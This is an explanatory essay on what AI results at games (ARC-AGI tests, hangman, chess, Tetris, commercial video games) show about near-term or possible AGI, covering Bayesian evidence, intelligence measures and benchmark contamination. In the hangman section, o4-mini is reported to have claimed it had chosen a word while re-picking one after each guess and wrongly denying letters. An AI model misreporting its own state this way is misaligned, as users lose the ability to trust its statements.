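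A contributor to an online forum took the 3% as clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence. The contributor also argued that models were only somewhat better than two years earlier and would probably improve only somewhat over the next two. They concluded that AGI was very unlikely in the near future and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress.

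Fifteen months later, in July 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%. In September, OpenAI itself reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scores are far above the human average, although developers may have achieved part of the gain by preparing their models for this type of test. ARC Prize has since introduced ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games.

The post was right that o3 fell short of human ability on these puzzles, but its expectation of slow improvement proved wrong on the measure it had recommended. This does not refute the timing claim, since AGI could still be far off for other reasons, and the post had said in advance that a human-level score would not show that a model was an AGI. But a low score is evidence against near-term AGI only if a high score would have been at least slight evidence for it. Anyone persuaded by the 3% score should therefore have come to see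 near-term AGI as somewhat more likely by July 2026.

### Two games of hangman

The same post gave hangman as a second example. The post's author asked o4-mini to choose a word and guessed B. o4-mini replied that the word had no B, then revealed that it was "butterfly". In a second game, it rejected A, E, I, O, U and Y, then gave the word as "schmaltziness".

A commenter played hangman with o4-mini without trouble, both as the guesser and as the one choosing the word. The author's original opening prompt also worked. But the commenter reported that, when asked for a harder word and a vaguer clue, the model looked for a new word after each guess in its visible reasoning, even though it claimed to have chosen one at the start. When the commenter gave up, the model said it had lost track of the word.

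The model may have had nowhere to store its secret word. A chatbot works from the text of the conversation, and some systems discard its private reasoning between turns. If the word appeared only in the discarded reasoning, the model could not look it up later. Letting the model save the word in a hidden note would test this. If that solved the problem, the harness would be mainly at fault.

The author replied that "can play" might mean anything from succeeding once to succeeding every time. That useful distinction also applies to the claim that o4-mini *cannot* play. The commenter's successful games refute that claim if it means that the model never succeeds, but not if it means only that the model was unreliable, which would take many more games to measure. Either way, hangman was very weak evidence for the post's timing claim.

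### Chatbots against a 1979 chess program

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at Citrix, posted on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had lost badly to the beginner level of Video Chess, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 games console. He wrote that ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. Its replies attributed the errors to the Atari's symbols, but it played no better after he switched to standard chess notation. He later reported that Microsoft's Copilot had lost too.

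These were informal demonstrations. One person relayed the moves, and the prompts and his corrections could have affected the play. A single game is also weak evidence of how often a chatbot would lose or how well other models would do.

Controlled tests from later in 2025 nevertheless found that most LLMs played chess badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models, and only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, although all of them could ask for a list of legal moves. Against chess engines, o3 at its low reasoning setting had an Elo rating of 758. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so if the scales are comparable, a player rated 758 would score less than 2% against the 1500-rated club player whom Mac Hack beat in the 1960s.

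*ChessArena* (2025) compared models' choices with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt, and found the most room for improvement without the list. Even a small model that the researchers had trained on chess did worse without it, and one of its scores fell from 96.9 to 66.3. This fits Marcus's claim that LLMs do not keep a reliable record of the board. But that can't fully explain the failures, because most models in *LLM CHESS* could look up the legal moves and still chose badly among them.

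Deep Blue showed long ago that computers can play chess, so a chatbot's defeat by a much simpler computer does not support the claim that computers cannot reach general intelligence. The defeat is again evidence about a method, and it is less clear whether the weakness is inherent to LLMs. *ChessArena* reported that chess training substantially improved a small model, so at least some of the weakness depends on what models are trained on. These tests also predate the models of 2026, and the jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores is a good reason not to assume that the newest models play at the same level.

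## Playing games never seen before

The rules of chess, hangman and the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web, as is advice on how to play them. An LLM may therefore do well at these games by drawing on what people have already worked out. A new game offers less such help. The player has to learn how it works, decide what to aim for and improve along the way, so a new game better tests the ability to handle new tasks, which the definition of AGI requires. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

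*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between general learning methods, which work for many games, and general players, which can move from one game to another once trained. DreamerV3, for example, used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks but had to learn each task separately. A person who has played one racing game can use some of that experience in the next. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) sets a stricter condition by requiring a player to cope when the rules change during play, with no warning and no earlier data to learn from.

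### The top-100 test

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has long recommended video games as a test of general intelligence. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he called general video game playing the ideal testbed for AGI research. In a 2026 position paper, Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle propose testing whether a system can play any of the top 100 games on Steam, a store for computer games, or on Apple's App Store, with no more playing time than a human would need. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their view that researchers are "nowhere near solving" this challenge and "not even seriously attempting" it.

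The charts change as new games come out, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test. But popular games attract reviews and walkthroughs, and an LLM may have learned from these even if it has never played the games. A strict test would have to use games released after the model's training ended.

In *10k challenge can ai finish a game*, a programmer who writes as vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that finishes Gambonanza, a game on Steam, on its own and without prior knowledge. vjeux took about two hours to beat the game the first time.

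### What each method lacks

Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle doubt that current methods can pass their test. According to NYU Tandon's summary of their reasons, reinforcement learning usually takes millions or even billions of practice games, and the resulting player may depend on details that don't matter, so changing the colours or moving objects elsewhere on the screen can make it fail.

Planning programs adapt more easily, because they try out moves in a simulation and compare the results. The Tetris programs that calculate every possible placement do this in a simple way. But planning needs a fast and accurate simulation, and most modern video games don't provide one.

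LLMs have learned mainly from text, not from records of what happened when a player pressed a button. They also have no good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play. The position paper predicts "almost certain failure" for an LLM that faces a new game. When an LLM succeeds at a well-known game, it often relies on a harness designed for that game and does much worse without it.

Some researchers are trying to remove the obstacle to planning. Luo and colleagues describe GameNGen, a network that learned from recordings of play how a game responds to a player's actions, and Dreamer 4, which trains a player inside a similar simulation. Such simulations are less useful for a game that nobody has played yet, because there are no recordings to learn from. A player trained in one can also learn to exploit errors that don't exist in the real game.

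### Learning speed

A more general argument against programs is that they need too much practice. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, practised far more than any human could. According to this argument, a machine that needs that much experience to match people who have played for a few years lacks the ability to learn quickly that makes people generally intelligent.

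Popular Science gives a less extreme example. A program that uses curiosity-based reinforcement learning, which rewards exploration, may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play. An average person usually works out unfamiliar game mechanics in under ten hours. The program presses about 30 keys a second, so the difference is much larger in actions than in hours. The comparison is uneven, however, because working out a game's mechanics isn't the same as finishing it.

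One reply is that counting only the hours spent on a new game leaves out the years of experience people bring to it. Somebody who sees a key and a locked door knows what to try first, while a program that starts from nothing has to discover this by accident. Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle themselves say that designers tailor games to human abilities and common sense, and that babies take 18 to 24 months to learn to identify individual objects.

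The reply is a good reason not to treat slow learning from scratch as proof of low intelligence. But an AGI could also have prior experience, and developers already train LLMs on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If LLMs still learn new games more slowly than people, either their experience is the wrong kind or they use it poorly. Neither explanation implies that every computer must learn slowly, so the argument supports at most a claim about particular methods.

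### Why good programmers can be bad players

NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* describes the paradox that an LLM can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of Saltline, a shooting game, from a single prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback.

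Togelius thinks LLMs program well because programming is itself a "well-behaved game", Smith reports in *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*. Its rules are clear, its goal is well defined, and running the program shows immediately whether it works. Developers have also trained LLMs on huge amounts of code. On this view, an LLM's skill at programming is like AlphaGo's skill at Go, and it doesn't show that the model could master an unfamiliar game.

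A program can do other things, including play games, and the comparison with Go leaves out this important difference. *Game2Player* (2026) compares programs written by AI coding agents with models that choose their own moves from what they see. The programs made much more progress in racing games, averaging 100.0 compared with 18.2 for the best of four such models, and in rhythm games, averaging 80.0 compared with 33.1.

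These two types of game have the largest gaps, so they don't represent the whole benchmark of 287 tasks in 43 games. The agents produced no program for 42 of the tasks. The researchers also looked for games with a stable starting point and goals a player can reach fairly quickly, which makes programs easier to test. Still, the racing scores fit the pattern of TetrisBench, where models that chose bad moves themselves could write programs that played well.

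### Arcade games as text

Togelius has updated a game benchmark for LLMs, and said of the models in an interview quoted by NYU, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark he helped develop, gives a more detailed picture. It converts more than a hundred simple arcade games into text. The model receives a map made of typed characters, the rules in English, its position and a list of possible actions. It chooses one action and then gets a new prompt, with no record of what it did before.

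GPT-4o-mini tried each of the 540 levels once and failed 477. Only about half of its actions had a meaningful effect on the game. The others included walking into walls, doing nothing and undoing the previous move.

Li and colleagues also compared several models on six of the games, giving each model five attempts at every level. The table shows how often some of these models, and two programs trained by reinforcement learning, won at three of the games.

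| Player | Aliens | Escape | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 16.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (DQN) | 56.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |

The model given the full test was therefore one of the weakest. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better at some games, but none of the four LLMs in the table won any level of Boulder Dash. Programs that search through possible moves were more reliable overall.

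The models had no memory of earlier moves, but Li and colleagues found that adding a record of up to 20,000 tokens did not raise win rates in most games. A bigger problem with using these results as evidence about new games is familiarity, since Sokoban is a well-known puzzle and was probably in the models' training data. However, the benchmark's design lets researchers write new games quickly.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) tested models on two-player strategy games that an LLM had invented and coded. Programs learned each game by playing against themselves, and a model's score was the proportion of games it won against these programs. The models were weakest at planning over several turns and at applying a game's description to new situations. But their opponents had already practised, so a loss doesn't show that a person new to the game would have done better.

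### Knowing the rules

A player can lose because it misapplies the rules or because it plans badly. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested the use of rules separately, without requiring the models to win, in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language exact enough for software to check every answer. In the simplest task, the models received a position and a move and had to list all the facts that would be true in the next position.

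The researchers measured the overlap between a model's list and the correct one by dividing the number of facts in both lists by the number in at least one. In noughts and crosses, for example, if each of the nine squares counts as one fact and the model gets one square wrong, the lists share eight of ten different facts, so the overlap is 80%. The researchers also counted how often the whole list was correct.

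| Model | Average overlap | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.3% | 31.3% |

The second measure matters more for planning, because a mistake in one position carries over to the next. In chess, Llama's lists had an average overlap of 97.3%, but only 15% of them were completely correct.

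The researchers also disguised the games by replacing meaningful names, such as those of chess pieces, with random strings or unrelated words, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about how a rook moves. Three of the four models generally did well in most conditions, but accuracy fell when they had to work out several moves in a row. Small errors add up, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. With a 95.6% chance of getting each step right, even Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the correct position after ten moves only about 64% of the time.

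These results make it unlikely that LLMs fail at new games simply because they can't apply written rules. They don't refute Marcus's claim that LLMs keep no reliable record of the board, because the simplest task gave the models the full position each time.

### Two minutes with each game

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the top-100 test, but smaller and with actual human scores. The researchers selected 100 popular games from Steam and the App Store and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a simplified version of each. People tried these versions and asked for changes until the games worked properly. To make it harder for developers to train models on the games, the researchers released only ten of them.

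The 106 human participants each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the test software paused the game after every second of play. At each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose its actions for the next second. The models took at least 12 times as long as people to complete two minutes of play.

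The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median human score for each game was set at 100. This average was a geometric mean, the 100th root of the product of the 100 game scores. A geometric mean keeps a few very high scores from dominating the result, but it also gives very low scores a lot of weight. A model that scored 1, the minimum, on 35 games and 20 on the other 65 would have an ordinary average of about 13 and a geometric mean of 7.

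The actual scores had a similar pattern. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human median in most of the others. They beat the median in a few games where a simple strategy was enough.

Slow reactions might explain part of the gap. People saw the game at 60 frames a second, while a model had to choose a full second of actions at a time. But the models had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves, which suggests reaction speed was not the only problem.

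The experiment measures how well a player does at first sight, not how much they learn over the tens of hours that some games take. People who compared clips of the new versions with the originals rated the mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity, so the games weren't entirely new, and some participants and models may have had a head start. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

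### Longer games

Success at a long game may depend heavily on the harness, the custom software built around the model. According to AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the adventure game Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but it needed such software, took far longer than a human player, and repeatedly made strange mistakes. Pokémon Blue is also decades old, and many guides to it exist. The run shows that an LLM with enough help can finish a long game, but it's weak evidence of how the same model would handle a new one.

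Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a more direct attempt to build a player that can move between games. It combines an agent for three-dimensional games with Gemini's reasoning abilities, and DeepMind says it can play games it was not specifically trained on. It plays No Man's Sky, for example, in which players explore a vast universe. Luo and colleagues group SIMA 2 with players that use the same trained network in several games, unlike AlphaStar, which plays only StarCraft II. Togelius and his co-authors still think such systems are far from matching human players. Being able to play an unfamiliar game is also a lower standard than winning it in the time a person would need.

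Even familiar games can be difficult for the newest models. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played *Slay the Spire* at the highest difficulty. In this game, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. The models struggled in the later stages and lost because they played too cautiously.

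### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without written instructions. The player has to discover how each game works, infer its goal and decide what to do. The models tested on AI GameStore, by contrast, received a description of each game. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize uses 100% as the human baseline.

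Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release, 0.50%, according to results revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard score for comparisons because that harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed for context management, which means deciding what information from a long session to keep in the model's input.

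The lower score is fairer for comparing models, while the higher one shows what Astra can do when its developer's own software manages its memory. A person would also play badly if somebody kept taking away their notes. But given the 37-point difference, it would be a mistake to credit the model alone with 99.9%.

OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI. This caution makes sense whichever score one prefers, because a system could solve every game in the collection and still fail at other intellectual tasks, including longer games in which a mistake has consequences hours later.

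The scores still undermine the position paper's claim of "almost certain failure", which fairly described LLMs' results on ARC-AGI-3 in March but doesn't fit a model that scores 62.7% with a harness that doesn't favour its developer. Such rapid improvement also seems to weaken the paper's suggestion that progress would probably require entirely new architectures, although outsiders don't know everything that OpenAI and Anthropic changed between models.

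The paper's point about supporting software still holds in a modified form. Astra did much better with OpenAI's context management, but deciding what to remember is useful in any long task, unlike software written to help a model play one particular game. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a system could pass the top-100 test, because its games are not the commercial games that Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle had in mind. To pass that test, a system would have to learn a game like *Slay the Spire* in about the time a person needs, and then do the same with the other games in the top 100.

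## What a game score can and cannot show

A game score is evidence for a claim about general intelligence only if the score is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the score if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true.

The new odds of a hypothesis are its starting odds multiplied by the ratio. If you think the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, the starting odds are 1 to 1. A ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The odds don't change if the ratio is 1, however impressive or embarrassing the result looks.

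### Three results and how much they count

The hypothesis in this table is that the best AI systems are nearly general, meaning close to being an AGI. Its starting probability is 50%. All the numbers are illustrative guesses.

| Result | Probability if nearly general | Probability if not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised program gets a very high Tetris score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
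| An LLM fails at Tetris through an awkward interface | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |
| An LLM fails at many unseen games after as much practice as a person would need | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |

A specialised program's Tetris score is not evidence of how close anyone is to building an AGI, because people can write a formula that clears millions of lines either way. The same can be true of much harder games. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players at StarCraft II but could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. Even weak human players can play on a new map without trouble.

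You can learn more about a person than about a program from a high score. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also work for other tasks.

In the second case, even a nearly general model might fail if it had to read screenshots and press one key at a time, so its failure is only weak evidence. Success would be much stronger evidence. With the same numbers, the model has a 0.4 chance of succeeding if it is nearly general and a 0.05 chance if it isn't. Success is 8 times as likely for a nearly general model, so seeing it would raise the probability that the model is nearly general from 50% to 89%.

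The third result is the strongest evidence because it has fewer other explanations. The model can't have memorised the games, it has had enough practice, and one awkward interface is unlikely to explain failures at many of them. But the conclusion still depends on the guessed probabilities. Someone who thinks a nearly general model would often fail at real-time games because it reacts too slowly might put the probability of failure at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The result would then lower the probability of the hypothesis only to 36%.

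If the same flaw in an awkward interface caused ten failures, the last nine add almost no evidence. Treating the ten as independent would mean multiplying by 0.63 ten times, which would wrongly lower the probability to about 1%. Fixing the interface would give a better test, but ARC Prize notes in its report on Snake that a game tests a model's intelligence less when more of the developer's intelligence goes into the set-up, as it would have if the models had been offered only legal moves.

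### "Impossible" and "not yet"

Failures at games can be evidence that AGI is not near. They can't help us tell whether AGI is impossible for any computer or possible but not near, because we should expect today's systems to fail in either case.

Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the first column below and then learns that the best LLMs have failed at many unseen games. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance of failure, and rescaling the results to total 100%, gives the last column.

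| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | 20% | 0.9 | 31% |
| AGI is possible but not near | 40% | 0.9 | 62% |
| AGI is near | 40% | 0.1 | 7% |

The impossibility claim has become more likely, but only because probability has shifted from the third hypothesis to both of the first two. "Possible but not near" was twice as likely as "impossible" before the failures and still is. Someone who was already sure that AGI isn't near would therefore have no reason to change their mind about whether it is possible.

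If computers kept failing for a very long time, the failures could slowly become evidence that AGI is impossible. A century or two of serious effort would probably produce AGI if it is possible, so failure beyond that would be somewhat surprising. A few years is much too short a time for poor scores to provide such evidence. For now, the case for impossibility has to rest on arguments such as those from logic or complex systems.

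### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on any one game. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn it into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here μ is an environment, which can be a game or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. To get an agent's score, you would multiply its expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then add up the results.

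Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. They give simple environments more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

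A single game hardly affects an agent's score on this measure. If the shortest program for Tetris were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, to the score. An environment that rewards the agent for not repeating its last action needs a far shorter program. If that program were 20 bits long, the environment's weight would be about one in a million. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because the simple program can learn a little in many environments. The record Tetris program would score no better than Deep Blue, and failing at Tetris would barely lower a more general system's score.

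Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate them by sampling. They generate random programs in a tiny programming language, use each one as an environment and average the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments count for more. But Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of language can change the results significantly. If a language makes it easy to work with lists, for example, environments based on lists have shorter programs and get more weight.

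*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing agents in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's measure also fits the usual idea of AGI poorly. They suggest that people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. A machine could therefore get a good score without being able to do what people do.

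### Skill for a given amount of practice

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns. He argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any game by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

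In a slightly simplified notation, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> θ<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> × G / (P + E) ]

The average is over a chosen range of tasks T. For each task, θ<sub>T</sub> is the level of skill required and ω<sub>T</sub> is the value people place on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is the probability that its training follows that course. The most important part is the fraction at the end:

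- P is prior knowledge, the share of a good solution that the system already contains when training begins.
- E is experience, the amount of new and relevant information the system receives during training.
- G is generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that is missing from both the initial system and the simplest program that does best in training. If that program is already good enough for the test, G is zero.

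Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game. For both, G is 0.4 and P is 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The second needs experience of 1.8, so its fraction is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The first system gets four times as much credit for the same skill.

Dellacherie's Tetris program gets practically no credit for intelligence, because he supplied the solution and left the program nothing to generalise. When a learning method has tuned the weights, Chollet credits the method rather than the finished player. By the same reasoning, an LLM could deserve credit for writing a good Tetris program, although any solution it learned from its training data counts as prior knowledge.

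Even if a program learned Tetris efficiently, Tetris would be only one of the tasks being averaged. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. This is a good reason to pay more attention to collections of unfamiliar games than to any score at Tetris or chess.

ARC-AGI-3 applies part of this idea by measuring how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. A model can therefore complete levels and still score close to zero if it uses far more actions than a person. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people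 would also score below 100%.

The formula does not count the computing a model does between actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that Astra's result with the Standard harness cost $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

Chollet's full measure is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. He doesn't claim it is the only correct definition, and he openly bases the choice of tasks on what people value. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

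### Why high scores mislead

Contamination makes high scores less informative, because a model that has seen the answers can do well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of a high score if it has the ability and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the model is initially 50% likely to have the ability, a high score raises that probability to 89%. If leaked answers increase the chance of a high score without the ability from 10% to 60%, the same score raises the probability only to 57%.

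In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith reviewed other researchers' evidence of such problems. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software. Top systems scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it, after finding that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. In research on other benchmarks, researchers removed wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models guessed what they were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no reliable general way to detect contamination, so people can rarely rule it out.

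The OpenAI audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems its evaluators examined, including tests that rejected working solutions. These were all problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, so the percentage doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, whereas contamination raises it. Both can affect the same question, because a model that passes a test despite its rejecting most correct solutions may have remembered the particular one it accepts.

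A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private software that was not available on the web. Leading models scored about 23% on it at release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this gap doesn't measure contamination alone, because the new tasks are also longer and harder.

Tuning a system to a test can raise its score even when nobody has leaked the answers. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers tried to use them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

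On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This would raise the published score even if the versions were equally good. If luck moves each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average.

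In an experiment that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score shows that the model could read a game and send its moves, so a bad interface probably doesn't explain the second. That makes the failure more informative than a failure at Tetris from screenshots.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of these problems proves their thesis, because the thesis covers every possible machine and the audits found faults only in particular tests. They also say that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly. They conclude, reasonably, that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but do not provide evidence that it is impossible.

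But they are also confident that any test that detects reliable adaptation will become a target for developers. This makes it hard to check their prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed material. They could dismiss any success, including Astra's on unfamiliar games, as tuning and count only the failures.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

ARC Prize holds that we have not achieved AGI as long as we can create problems that humans can solve but AI cannot. This follows almost directly from the definition of AGI. If a system keeps failing at something nearly everyone can do, and the interface isn't the cause, it is not an AGI, no matter how well it does elsewhere.

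The principle therefore supports the claim that AGI doesn't exist yet, but not the claim that it's impossible. It also provides little evidence about when AGI might arrive, because a system just short of AGI would still fail at some easy tasks.

Critics answer that a benchmark exaggerates the gap between people and AI when its designers choose tasks because AI fails at them. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test that looks easy to people but requires a type of intelligence AI struggles with. Suppose an AI system can do 950 of 1,000 tasks that people find easy. If a designer builds a benchmark from 20 of the other 50, people will score close to 100% and the system will score zero. ARC Prize would be right that the system isn't an AGI, but the score wouldn't show that it can do 95% of the tasks.

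The critics have a strong argument against using a low first score to predict when AGI will arrive. Designers who search for tasks that AI fails will probably find some whether or not AI is close to general intelligence, so a low first score is little evidence either way.

How long such a gap lasts is more informative. ARC Prize says models took until 2024 to reach human-comparable performance on ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019. On ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, a model was well above the human average by July 2026. Alberto reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% about three months later. Astra reached 62.7% in September. The gaps have been closing faster, perhaps because newer models are better at unfamiliar tasks, but developers may also have become better at preparing models for this kind of test.

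Closing one gap doesn't show that there are no others. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 a limited test in closed environments. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He says the key question is how robust Astra's abilities are.

Marcus also feels vindicated, because ARC Prize found that Astra builds a compact symbolic model of each game, the kind of explicit model he has long recommended. Astra's success fits his view that such models are important. But he had also argued that the systems behind chatbots fail to build reliable ones, and Astra's results are evidence that at least one newer system can do so in some unfamiliar games.
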